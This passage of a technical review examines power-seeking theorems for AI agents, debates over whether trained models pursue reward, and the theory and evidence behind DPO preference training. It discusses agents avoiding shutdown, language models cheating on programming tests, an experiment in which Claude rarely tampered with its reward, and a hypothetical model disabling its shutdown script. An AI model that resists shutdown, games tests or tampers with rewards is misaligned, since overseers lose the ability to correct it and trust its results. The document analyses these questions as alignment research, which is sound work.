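Suppose someone draws a reward between 0 and 1 for each state at random, including the waiting state. If the program is patient, with a discount factor very close to 1, only the final outcome matters. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. If the program cares only about the next step, it compares the candy with the waiting state, and waiting is optimal half the time. For any discount factor γ the share is

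$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{2\gamma}{3}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{6}$$

because the waiting state has an average reward of 1/2 and the better of the two later outcomes has an average of 2/3. At γ = 0.9 the share is 65%.

The share also rises as waiting opens up more outcomes. For a patient program with *n* such outcomes, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine. The program waits because the outcome with the highest reward is usually one of these, even if having a choice carries no reward of its own.

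Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions *R*:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s)-R(s)\right]$$

*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the value of the state under a policy that is optimal for *R*. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. A program that has taken the candy has no choices left, so its power is 1/2, the average of a random reward. In the waiting state it can pick the better of two outcomes, so its power is 2/3. One action seeks power compared with another if it leads to states with more power on average, so waiting seeks power in this sense.

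This differs from the claim that waiting is usually optimal, and one can be true without the other. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is still optimal twice as often, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

### What "most reward functions" means

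The proof doesn't need uniformly random rewards. It starts from any reward function and considers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six assignments:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best action for a patient program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
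| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Turner and colleagues call such a set of reassignments an orbit, and by "most reward functions" they mean at least half of every orbit, leaving out ties. Their argument uses a symmetry of the environment. If a reward function favours the candy, swapping the rewards for candy and hug produces one that favours waiting. Each function that favours the candy therefore has its own partner that favours waiting, so the functions that favour the candy can't be a majority. The same argument works in larger environments if the options available after one action contain a copy of the options available after the other.

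For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, the theorems need less symmetry. If there are three or more states in which the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. The agent can't leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

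By the same count, ending up without chocolate is optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown is special only because it rules out everything else. The result also depends on treating shutdown as one state. If taking the candy led to a choice of four flavours, with a separate reward for each, waiting would be optimal for only a third of reward functions. A reward function that depends on the state of the world after the agent is switched off could similarly distinguish many kinds of shutdown. Anyone modelling a real system has to decide how many kinds to include, because the theorems don't specify this.

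### Agents that miss the optimum

Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in real tasks see only part of their surroundings, but they expected their main conclusions to still hold.

In the candy example, a program that makes small mistakes still waits under most reward functions. Suppose a patient program will accept any outcome within 0.1 of the best. With uniformly random rewards, it has to wait under about 57% of reward functions, has to take the candy under about 24%, and may do either under the other 19%. Of the reward functions that force a choice, 70% force it to wait. Even if the program took the candy whenever either action was acceptable, it would still wait under about 57% of all reward functions.

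Failing to discover some of the options is more serious, because it can make most learned policies do the opposite of what most optimal policies do. An appendix to the paper describes an agent that can go left or right. Going left leads to two final outcomes, both easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them require pressing one particular button out of 10<sup>10,000,000,000</sup>. An optimal agent knows the correct buttons, so it goes right for three fifths of reward functions. An agent that learns by trial and error will never find them. It knows of two outcomes on the left and one on the right, so it goes left for two thirds of reward functions.

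Turner and colleagues concluded that power should depend on what an agent knows how to do, and defined a second version of power using the best policy the agent can find. Under this definition, the left side gives the learner more power until it finds the missing buttons. The theorem can still describe a limited agent, but we first have to work out which options that agent can find, and the table of transitions doesn't contain this information.

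### Rewards that somebody chose

Developers choose rewards deliberately rather than by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers are more likely to use some members of an orbit than others, and that they usually try to specify a good reward function. If a developer wants a program to take candy and rewards only that, the other two members of the orbit are irrelevant.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they need to exercise some judgement. Choosing a safe reward function might be hard, but Thorstad says this needs a separate argument.

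Turner answered a similar objection with an analogy. If you had reason to think that typing random strings usually made your computer explode, you wouldn't start typing your thesis just because a thesis isn't random. You would first find out what causes the explosions. This is sensible advice for someone who has never used the computer, but someone who has already typed several chapters on it has better evidence than how often random strings cause explosions.

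Real reward functions can also be worse than random ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. For example, a charity that wants to buy medicine might reward a program for raising money, and the program might then score well by never spending any. The reward for resources here comes from the designer's mistake, and counting random reward functions would not show how common such mistakes are.

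Thorstad's other main objection is that the theorems establish too little. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good reply to anyone who reasons from the usefulness of money to robbery, but it is less effective against the theorems, because a reward function can include fairness, and an optimal policy takes the whole reward function into account. He is right, though, that avoiding shutdown and keeping options open fall far short of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems show which of two actions is more often optimal, not how far an agent would go. Turner and colleagues also said they didn't yet formally understand when one agent's power-seeking takes power from others.

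### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

Even a perfectly chosen reward function is relevant to the theorems only if the agent's goal resembles it. Turner argued against assuming that it does in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, and this argument later became the main reason he changed his mind about his own theorems.

The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, for example, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza whenever it could collect the reward anyway. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning wouldn't normally produce such agents. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, shows why. After an action *a* in state *s* that leads to a total reward *R*, it changes the network's weights *w* by

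$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha R\,\nabla_{w}\log\pi_{w}(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, so a higher reward more strongly reinforces the action the network just took. Doubling the reward has the same effect on this update as doubling the step size α. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the rule doesn't require it to represent reward. If a program takes the candy in every training run, the reward for a hug never enters the calculation, so the trained program can't depend on it.

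Part of the disagreement is about words. The algorithm does target reward, since the REINFORCE update follows the gradient of expected reward on average. Turner's claim is about the policy that training produces. Similarly, evolution selects for having descendants, but many people use contraception because they have other goals.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online about the dispute, asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is. Systems that plan are the clearest examples of reward being the target. DeepMind's AlphaZero chooses moves in chess and Go by searching ahead and comparing estimates of who will win, and in training it is rewarded for winning. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay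 to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

Developers still train language models with PPO and GRPO, so the essay remains relevant to modern systems, although critics have said that this restriction makes it irrelevant. However, a language model has read about reinforcement learning before this training begins. Turner had argued that an agent is unlikely to acquire reward as its main goal early in training, when it does not know what reward is. He has since withdrawn that argument for language models, and he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. One of his reasons is that a model may have learned from its training text that clever AI systems try to maximise reward, and may then act as it expects such a system to act.

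Language models also often cheat on programming tasks, such as by writing code that prints the answers a test expects instead of solving the problem. Many people took this as proof that Turner was wrong. He replied that it shows a model finding an unintended way to pass the test, which isn't the same as caring about the reward for passing. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" in its reasoning could value reward for its own sake, or it could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

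Better evidence would come from cases where the two motives lead to different actions. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead the company's model Claude, step by step, to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that reward training didn't make that model seize control of its reward whenever it could. It's weaker evidence about the model's motives, since a system that valued reward might not think of tampering.

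If Turner is right, anyone who applies the theorems to the developer's reward function is counting the wrong things. He therefore now reads them as results about learned goals.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter θ and produces a choice. The parameter may be a reward function or something else, and the procedure may use it well or badly.

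Let *A* be a small set of outcomes, such as the candy, and *B* a larger one, such as the chocolate and the hug. A procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if rearranging the parameter can always redirect the choice. More exactly, there must be a rearrangement that turns every parameter for which *A* is more likely into one for which *B* is more likely. If there are *n* such rearrangements and they never lead to the same result, then in every orbit

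$$\text{number of parameters favouring }B\;\geq\;n\times\text{number favouring }A$$

The proof uses the same matching argument as before, but gives each parameter *n* partners instead of one. In the candy example, the candy can swap rewards with either of the other outcomes, so there are two rearrangements and the ratio is two to one.

The condition covers agents that do not seek high reward. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest reward waits under two thirds of reward functions, just as the optimal agent does, because the worst outcome is also usually one reached by waiting. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is an agent whose parameter is a number from 1 to 6. It has no goal in any ordinary sense, but it chooses *A* only if the number is 1, so five of the six parameters lead it to *B*.

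The theorem doesn't apply to some policies that ignore their parameter. For example, if a program takes the candy whatever the rewards are, no rearrangement of the rewards redirects it. But a program that picks one of the three outcomes at random also ignores its parameter, and it still counts as retargetable. It waits two thirds of the time under every reward function, so it meets the condition trivially, because no parameter ever needs redirecting.

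In intermediate cases, whether the theorem applies depends on how strong the habit is. Suppose a program takes the candy 30% of the time regardless and otherwise chooses the best outcome. It still waits 70% of the time whenever chocolate or a hug is best, so the theorem applies. If the habit rises to 60%, the program is more likely than not to take the candy under every reward function, and the theorem no longer applies. A trained network may have such habits from its starting weights or earlier training, so researchers have to measure them.

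Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They imagined giving a fixed reward for each item held at the end. DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, whatever the rewards are. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it would stay in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword.

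"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" suggests that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful training method can teach many different tasks. On this view, the theorem should describe trained systems better as they improve. That is plausible for exploration. But the argument about Montezuma's Revenge is reasoning about what such algorithms would learn, and confirming it would take many training runs with rearranged rewards.

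The theorem does not require optimality, but it does require every rearranged parameter to belong to the set of parameters under consideration. This condition is easy to meet if the set includes every possible reward function, but the ratio then counts functions that developers may never choose. If the set includes only the reward functions that a developer might seriously use, some rearrangements will produce functions outside it, and the ratio no longer follows.

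### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the other difficulty, that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward. They assume only that it learns some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal, and they call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows how large the set can be. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that ran to the end might have learned to seek the coin or to reach the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

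Now put a trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Its training reveals nothing about how it values the states it could reach from here, since it has never visited them. Anyone can therefore rearrange the rewards of these states without making the goal incompatible with training. Suppose that under some compatible goal the best action is to shut down. Then the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any other state to which the agent could keep returning. Swapping its reward with that of one of the others gives a goal under which carrying on is better. With *n* other states, at least

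$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the training-compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown (again leaving out ties). This comes to 90% if there are nine of them.

A state counts towards *n* only if the agent can visit it often and early enough for the discounted number of visits to exceed 1. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, it must be able to get there within 22 steps when the discount factor is 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to 459 steps, so more patient agents have more reasons to carry on.

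Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If every other state gave a reward of −1 per visit and shutdown gave 0, shutting down at once would be optimal.

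The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to accept. A learner that chose at random among all the rules that fit its training examples would do no better than guessing on new ones, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. Networks do much better, so training must strongly favour some rules over others. In new levels, the CoinRun agent ran to the end, as it had in training, rather than behaving as if its goal were a random draw. If training nearly always picks from the same small subset of goals, counting all the compatible goals can't predict an agent's behaviour.

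In an online discussion of the paper, one critic made a related objection and doubted that the result applies to language models. A reply defended the result by arguing that agents develop motives that correlate with past rewards, and that some of these motives will probably lead to power-seeking because power helps to earn many kinds of reward. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what training tends to reward, and it does not depend on the proportion *n*/(*n* + 1).

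*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI systems treat human override, describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as replacing one idealisation, optimality, with another, training-compatibility. This seems fair, but the change is still progress because the new assumption concerns trained agents and experimenters can test it.

### What an experiment would have to show

*The Veto Variable* claims that power-seeking has been proved or measured for optimal policies, for training-compatible goals and in small grid worlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

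Incidents involving such systems are hard to interpret. Suppose a language model is told to finish ten problems, learns that a script will switch it off after the fifth, and disables the script. It may value its own survival, or it may have a goal that it can't achieve once it is off, as in the theorems. But it may also have treated the instruction to finish as more important than the script, or be imitating one of the many stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off.

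Even if the experimenter could rule out every reading except the second, the case would be weak evidence about the theorems. They concern the proportion of parameter settings that lead to a behaviour, and a single model results from one setting that someone chose for a reason. If the theorem implies that two thirds of agents will wait and the alternative is that half will, one agent that waits is only a third more likely under the theorem. Running the same model a thousand times doesn't help much, because it repeats the same setting. A model that accepts shutdown every time is no counterexample either, since the theorems allow for a minority that does. Experiments can only test whether the theorems' conclusions transfer to trained systems, because the theorems themselves follow from their assumptions and no experiment could refute them.

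A direct test would train many agents in the same environment with the same algorithm, changing only which outcome gets which reward. If the first action leads to one outcome and the second leads to nine, 90% of the agents should take the second. With 200 agents, the observed share would usually fall between about 86% and 94%. The experimenter could then move outcomes from one action to the other and check whether the share changes as predicted. If it didn't, the first things to examine would be the agents' habits or failures of exploration.

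Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained agent's goal is a random draw from the goals compatible with its training rewards. Testing this requires a different experiment, in which the experimenter keeps the rewards fixed, trains many agents from different random starting weights, and then puts each agent in a new situation with a shutdown button and *n* other places to stay. If the assumption held, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the agents would avoid the button, and they would scatter among the other places. If nearly all of them went to the same place, the assumption would be wrong, even if none of them pressed the button.

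For language models, one could train copies of a single model on the same simulated task, again rearranging which outcome each copy is meant to pursue. The test would be most informative if shutdown kept more options open than continuing did. For example, the model could either continue with one remaining outcome or be switched off and restarted later with a choice of nine. An agent that avoids shutdown out of habit or in imitation of a story should still resist it, but under the theorems, applied to the outcomes after the restart, about 90% of the copies should allow it.

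## Do methods derived from an optimal-policy formula keep its guarantees?

Researchers can also use an exact formula for an optimal policy to design a training method. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then uses an algorithm such as PPO to train the language model to earn high reward. DPO replaces both steps with one stage of supervised learning and, under the assumptions of its derivation, yields the same policy.

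### From a reward to a loss

For a given prompt, a policy π gives each possible answer *y* a probability. RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward *r* without straying far from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number *b* is the strength of the penalty.

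To find the exact optimum, define a new policy

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

where *Z* is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra, the quantity to maximise becomes *b* log *Z* − *b* KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

This step assumes that the policy can take any form, which is true of a table with a separate entry for every prompt and answer. Rafailov and colleagues state the assumption in an appendix, where they derive the optimum for "a general non-parametric policy class". A network with a finite number of weights usually can't match π\* exactly.

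Solving the same formula for the reward gives

$$r(y)=b\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+b\log Z$$

Nobody can calculate *Z* for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Fortunately, only differences in reward matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, a person prefers answer *y<sub>w</sub>* to answer *y<sub>l</sub>* with probability σ(*r*(*y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*y<sub>l</sub>*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). The *Z* terms cancel in the subtraction. DPO then puts the network π<sub>θ</sub> in place of π\* and trains it to predict the recorded choices, with this loss for each pair:

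$$-\log\sigma\left(b\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-b\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The network starts out identical to the reference, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69.

The guarantee also needs plenty of votes on each pair, but many data sets record only one. A table would fit a single vote by pushing the probability of the rejected answer towards zero, however large *b* was. A network's shared weights break the guarantee, but they also let it apply what it learns from one pair to others. This makes single votes much more useful and is part of the reason that DPO can learn from real data.

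### When the ideal solution ranks the worse answer first

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and *b* = 0.5. The formula multiplies the better answer's reference probability by *e*² ≈ 7.39 and leaves the other's unchanged. If the reference gives each answer 50%, the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 7.39/8.39, or 88%.

If the reference gives the better answer only 10% probability, the two weights are 0.739 and 0.9, and the optimum gives it 45%. The worse answer is still more likely, although the calculation is exact. Always giving the better answer would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The optimum's total is 0.25, and the unchanged reference's is 0.10.

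With this penalty, the worse answer is more likely at the optimum whenever the better one has a probability below about 12% under the reference. A weaker penalty lowers that threshold. With *b* = 0.1, the better answer's probability rises from 10% under the reference to more than 99.9% at the optimum.

### How trained models rank answers

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often published models give the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They also used the formula for π\* to calculate how often a perfectly trained model would do so, given the same reference model and the proportion of raters who preferred each answer. The ideal figures below are medians over a range of penalty strengths:

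| Model | Correct rankings | Ideal | Correct, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted figures are below 50% at least partly because people tend to prefer longer answers, and every extra token makes an answer less probable. But adjusting for length brings the models only slightly above chance. The Gemma and Llama models, which were trained with reinforcement learning, did no better, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

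The ideal figures are probably too high. When all the raters agree, the calculation treats the preference as almost certain, even though a few raters can agree by chance. The ideal model can then overturn nearly any ranking in the reference. The published models may also have seen few prompts like the ones in the test.

A second experiment avoids the problem of unfamiliar prompts by checking the model's rankings on its training data. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with DPO. The loss fell steadily, but when the model was performing best on held-out data, it had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap on pairs already in the right order.

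They also proved how low the loss on a pair must fall before its ranking changes. If the reference makes the rejected answer *e<sup>c</sup>* times as likely as the preferred one, the loss must fall to −log σ(*bc*). In the example with 10% and 90%, that is 0.29, whereas the loss at the exact optimum is 0.31. Rankings of long answers can be much harder to change, because their log-probabilities are often in the hundreds and a gap of *c* = 30 is quite possible. With *b* = 0.1, the loss would then have to fall to 0.05.

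A wrong ranking doesn't mean that training failed. In the two-answer example, the optimum makes the better answer four and a half times as likely as before. Chen and colleagues also don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. The two measures rose together early in training, but once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

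### Preferred answers that become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower it while both become less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 passes:

| Passes | Average log-probability, preferred | Average log-probability, rejected | Gap |
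|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A fall of 61 in log-probability makes a typical preferred answer about 10<sup>26</sup> times less likely. That experiment trained for unusually long on unusually little data, but the effect also appears in ordinary runs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

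The probability of a preferred answer can fall even at the exact optimum. Suppose three answers have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the reference gives each a probability of one third, and *b* = 0.5. The optimum gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. People comparing the second and third answers usually prefer the second, but its probability falls from 33% to 12% because the first answer has a higher reward. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls such a fall benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

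Some of the fall may be unavoidable. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that a developer without a suitable reference model make one by training on the preferred answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument, based on the KL divergence, that if this reference matched the distribution of preferred answers perfectly, any departure from it would lower the average log-probability of those answers.

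But neither explanation covers the most worrying cases in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where models were trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. If a model kept a separate adjustable score for each token, as in the tabular case, every DPO step would raise the preferred token's score and lower the rejected one's, so the preferred token could only become more likely. In real networks, the preferred token sometimes became less likely, and probability could shift to tokens with the opposite meaning. The tabular argument fails here because the network's weights are shared, so an update to one token's score can change the others.

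*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observed this kind of spillover directly. One training step on one preference pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended, but it also raised the probability of other answers with a similar meaning. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer can therefore also lower that of the preferred answer if the two are similar.

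*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers another explanation for falls late in training, the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and one training step of size 1 pushes down only the last. The usual output function passes most of the lost probability to the answer that is already most likely. The first answer rises to 97%, and the second falls to 2.3% although nothing pushed it down directly. An upward push on the second answer would cancel this effect if each answer were a single token. In long answers, the two pushes mostly act after different preceding words, so they needn't cancel.

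Developers can counteract the fall by adding a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping preferred answers likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term. The average implied reward (*b* times the change in log-probability) stayed within about 0.07 of zero for preferred answers and fell to −14.2 for rejected ones. The experiment had no run without the term, so it doesn't show how much the term helped.

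### A best fit to the wrong set of rewards

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the policy can't represent every possible distribution over answers. Each setting of a network's weights implies a reward for every answer, through the formula that expresses reward in terms of the policy. A table that stores a separate probability for each answer to each prompt can imply any rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, but a network can imply only some of them. DPO picks the rewards the network can imply that best predict people's choices. If the true rewards are among them, DPO finds the same policy as ideal RLHF. If they aren't, the best fit depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, because DPO fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones.

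Their example has the same three rewards, 3, 2 and 1, but a policy with a single weight θ. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst answers are proportional to *e*<sup>−θ</sup>, *e*<sup>θ</sup> and 1, so the policy can make the middle answer more likely only by making the best one less likely. With *b* = 0.5, the results are:

| Policy | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
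|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Table, exact optimum | 87% | 12% | 2% | 2.85 |
| One weight, DPO comparing middle with worst | 2% | 87% | 12% | 1.90 |
| One weight, DPO comparing middle with best | 67% | 9% | 24% | 2.42 |
| One weight, exact reinforcement learning | 98% | 0.1% | 2% | 2.95 |

If the data compare only the middle and worst answers, DPO correctly learns that people prefer the middle one. It raises θ to match, almost eliminates the best answer and ends up with a lower average reward than the reference. The same thing happens if the data contain a few of the other comparisons but are still heavily unbalanced. More votes don't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Exact reinforcement learning with the right rewards avoids the problem because it looks at the average reward of the whole policy. (It even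 earns more reward than the table's optimum, but at the cost of a larger penalty.)

This example proves only that DPO has no general guarantee. A language model has billions of weights rather than one, so the example doesn't show how often real training runs go wrong in this way.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO. When a model has few weights, many different sets of rewards lead reinforcement learning to nearly the same policy. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and middle answers makes no difference near the reference, because the weight θ can only shift probability between those two answers. AuxDPO adds an extra trainable number to the implied reward of each answer in the data, and restricts these numbers to changes that, like this one, make no difference to the policy near the reference. The extra numbers can then account for people's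 preference for the middle answer over the worst, so θ no longer has to. If the data include all three comparisons, in any proportion, AuxDPO gives the best answer a probability of 67%.

This is still well below the 98% from exact reinforcement learning, because the two are proven to agree only when the penalty is strong. With *b* = 5, both give the best answer about 37% of the time.

In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, AuxDPO did better than DPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. Training on general preference data raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on the benchmark's own questions, with a fifth held out for the test, raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was also large when the researchers trained only a small part of a network, as the theory would suggest. But AuxDPO's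 extra numbers might help for other reasons, such as by absorbing mistaken votes. The experiments also compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so they don't test whether it matches RLHF.

### DPO and reinforcement learning in practice

Despite these problems, developers adopted DPO quickly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this to its simplicity and stable training. The original experiments were also encouraging. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summary beat the human-written one in 36% of comparisons, compared with 26% for PPO.

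Another of these experiments rewarded positive film reviews, with a classifier supplying the true reward. At any given distance from the reference model, DPO got more reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the true reward directly, so DPO came closer to their shared optimum. PPO isn't guaranteed to reach that optimum with a neural network either, so a proof that exact reinforcement learning beats DPO doesn't settle which method a developer should use.

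A separate reward model can also be wrong. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO, assuming each optimises perfectly. If the reward model can represent the true rewards but the policy can't represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If the policy is flexible enough but the reward model isn't, DPO is optimal and RLHF may not be. If neither model is flexible enough, either method can do better. The paper also finds that DPO can need more data than RLHF, even where the two would perform equally well with unlimited data.

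Recent experiments don't rank the methods consistently. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that SGRPO, a relative of the reinforcement learning method GRPO, beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points in models with 1.5 billion weights. But the ranking changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, so results at one size don't reliably predict results at another. None of the study's 20 DPO variants reliably beat the original, which suggests that correcting a flaw in the theory often makes little practical difference.

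Comparisons like this one can also mix up the effect of the algorithm with the effect of fresher data. Ordinary DPO trains on answers collected beforehand, while GRPO trains on answers from the current model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* notes that a version of DPO with fresh answers can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when neither the policy nor the reward model is flexible enough. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates the two effects by varying how often DPO updates the model that writes its training answers, from never to every step. It also notes that repeating DPO with new answers often improved results in earlier work. An advantage for GRPO over ordinary DPO may therefore come from its fresher data.

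### Working without the guarantee

When people say that DPO works, they usually mean that it improves a model. The experiments support this, but the guarantee in the derivation was the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the reference. A model can improve a great deal and still miss that optimum, just as the Atari player could play well with wrong values.

The missing guarantee matters most when a developer does something new. Suppose she has used DPO successfully and then collects far more comparisons between mediocre and bad answers than before. The new mix wouldn't matter for a policy as flexible as a table, as long as every comparison had enough votes, but with a network it can change which policy DPO finds. The three-answer example shows that the result can be worse than the reference. Her earlier successes are good evidence about similar models and data, but they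 don't rule this out, so she would need to test the new model's answers. She couldn't rely on a falling loss, because the loss also falls in the example where the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.90.

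## Do infinite-width and convex models guide real training?

The derivation of DPO treats the policy as a table. Theorists can also get an exactly solvable problem by keeping the neural network and letting its layers grow infinitely wide. One version of this limit describes most training poorly, but another led to a method that engineers use to choose settings for language models with billions of weights.

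### Training as a linear problem

A network's output depends on its weights θ in a complicated way, but close to the starting weights θ<sub>0</sub> a first-order expansion is a good approximation:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient ∇*f* lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes, and in this approximation it keeps its starting value throughout training. The output is then linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of the input *x*. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the approximation is attractive because it turns the highly non-convex problem of training a real network into a convex one, where any minimum is the best possible.

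Suppose the linearised network trains in very small steps on examples *x<sub>i</sub>* with correct answers *y<sub>i</sub>*, reducing the squared error. Its output for any input *x* then changes at the rate

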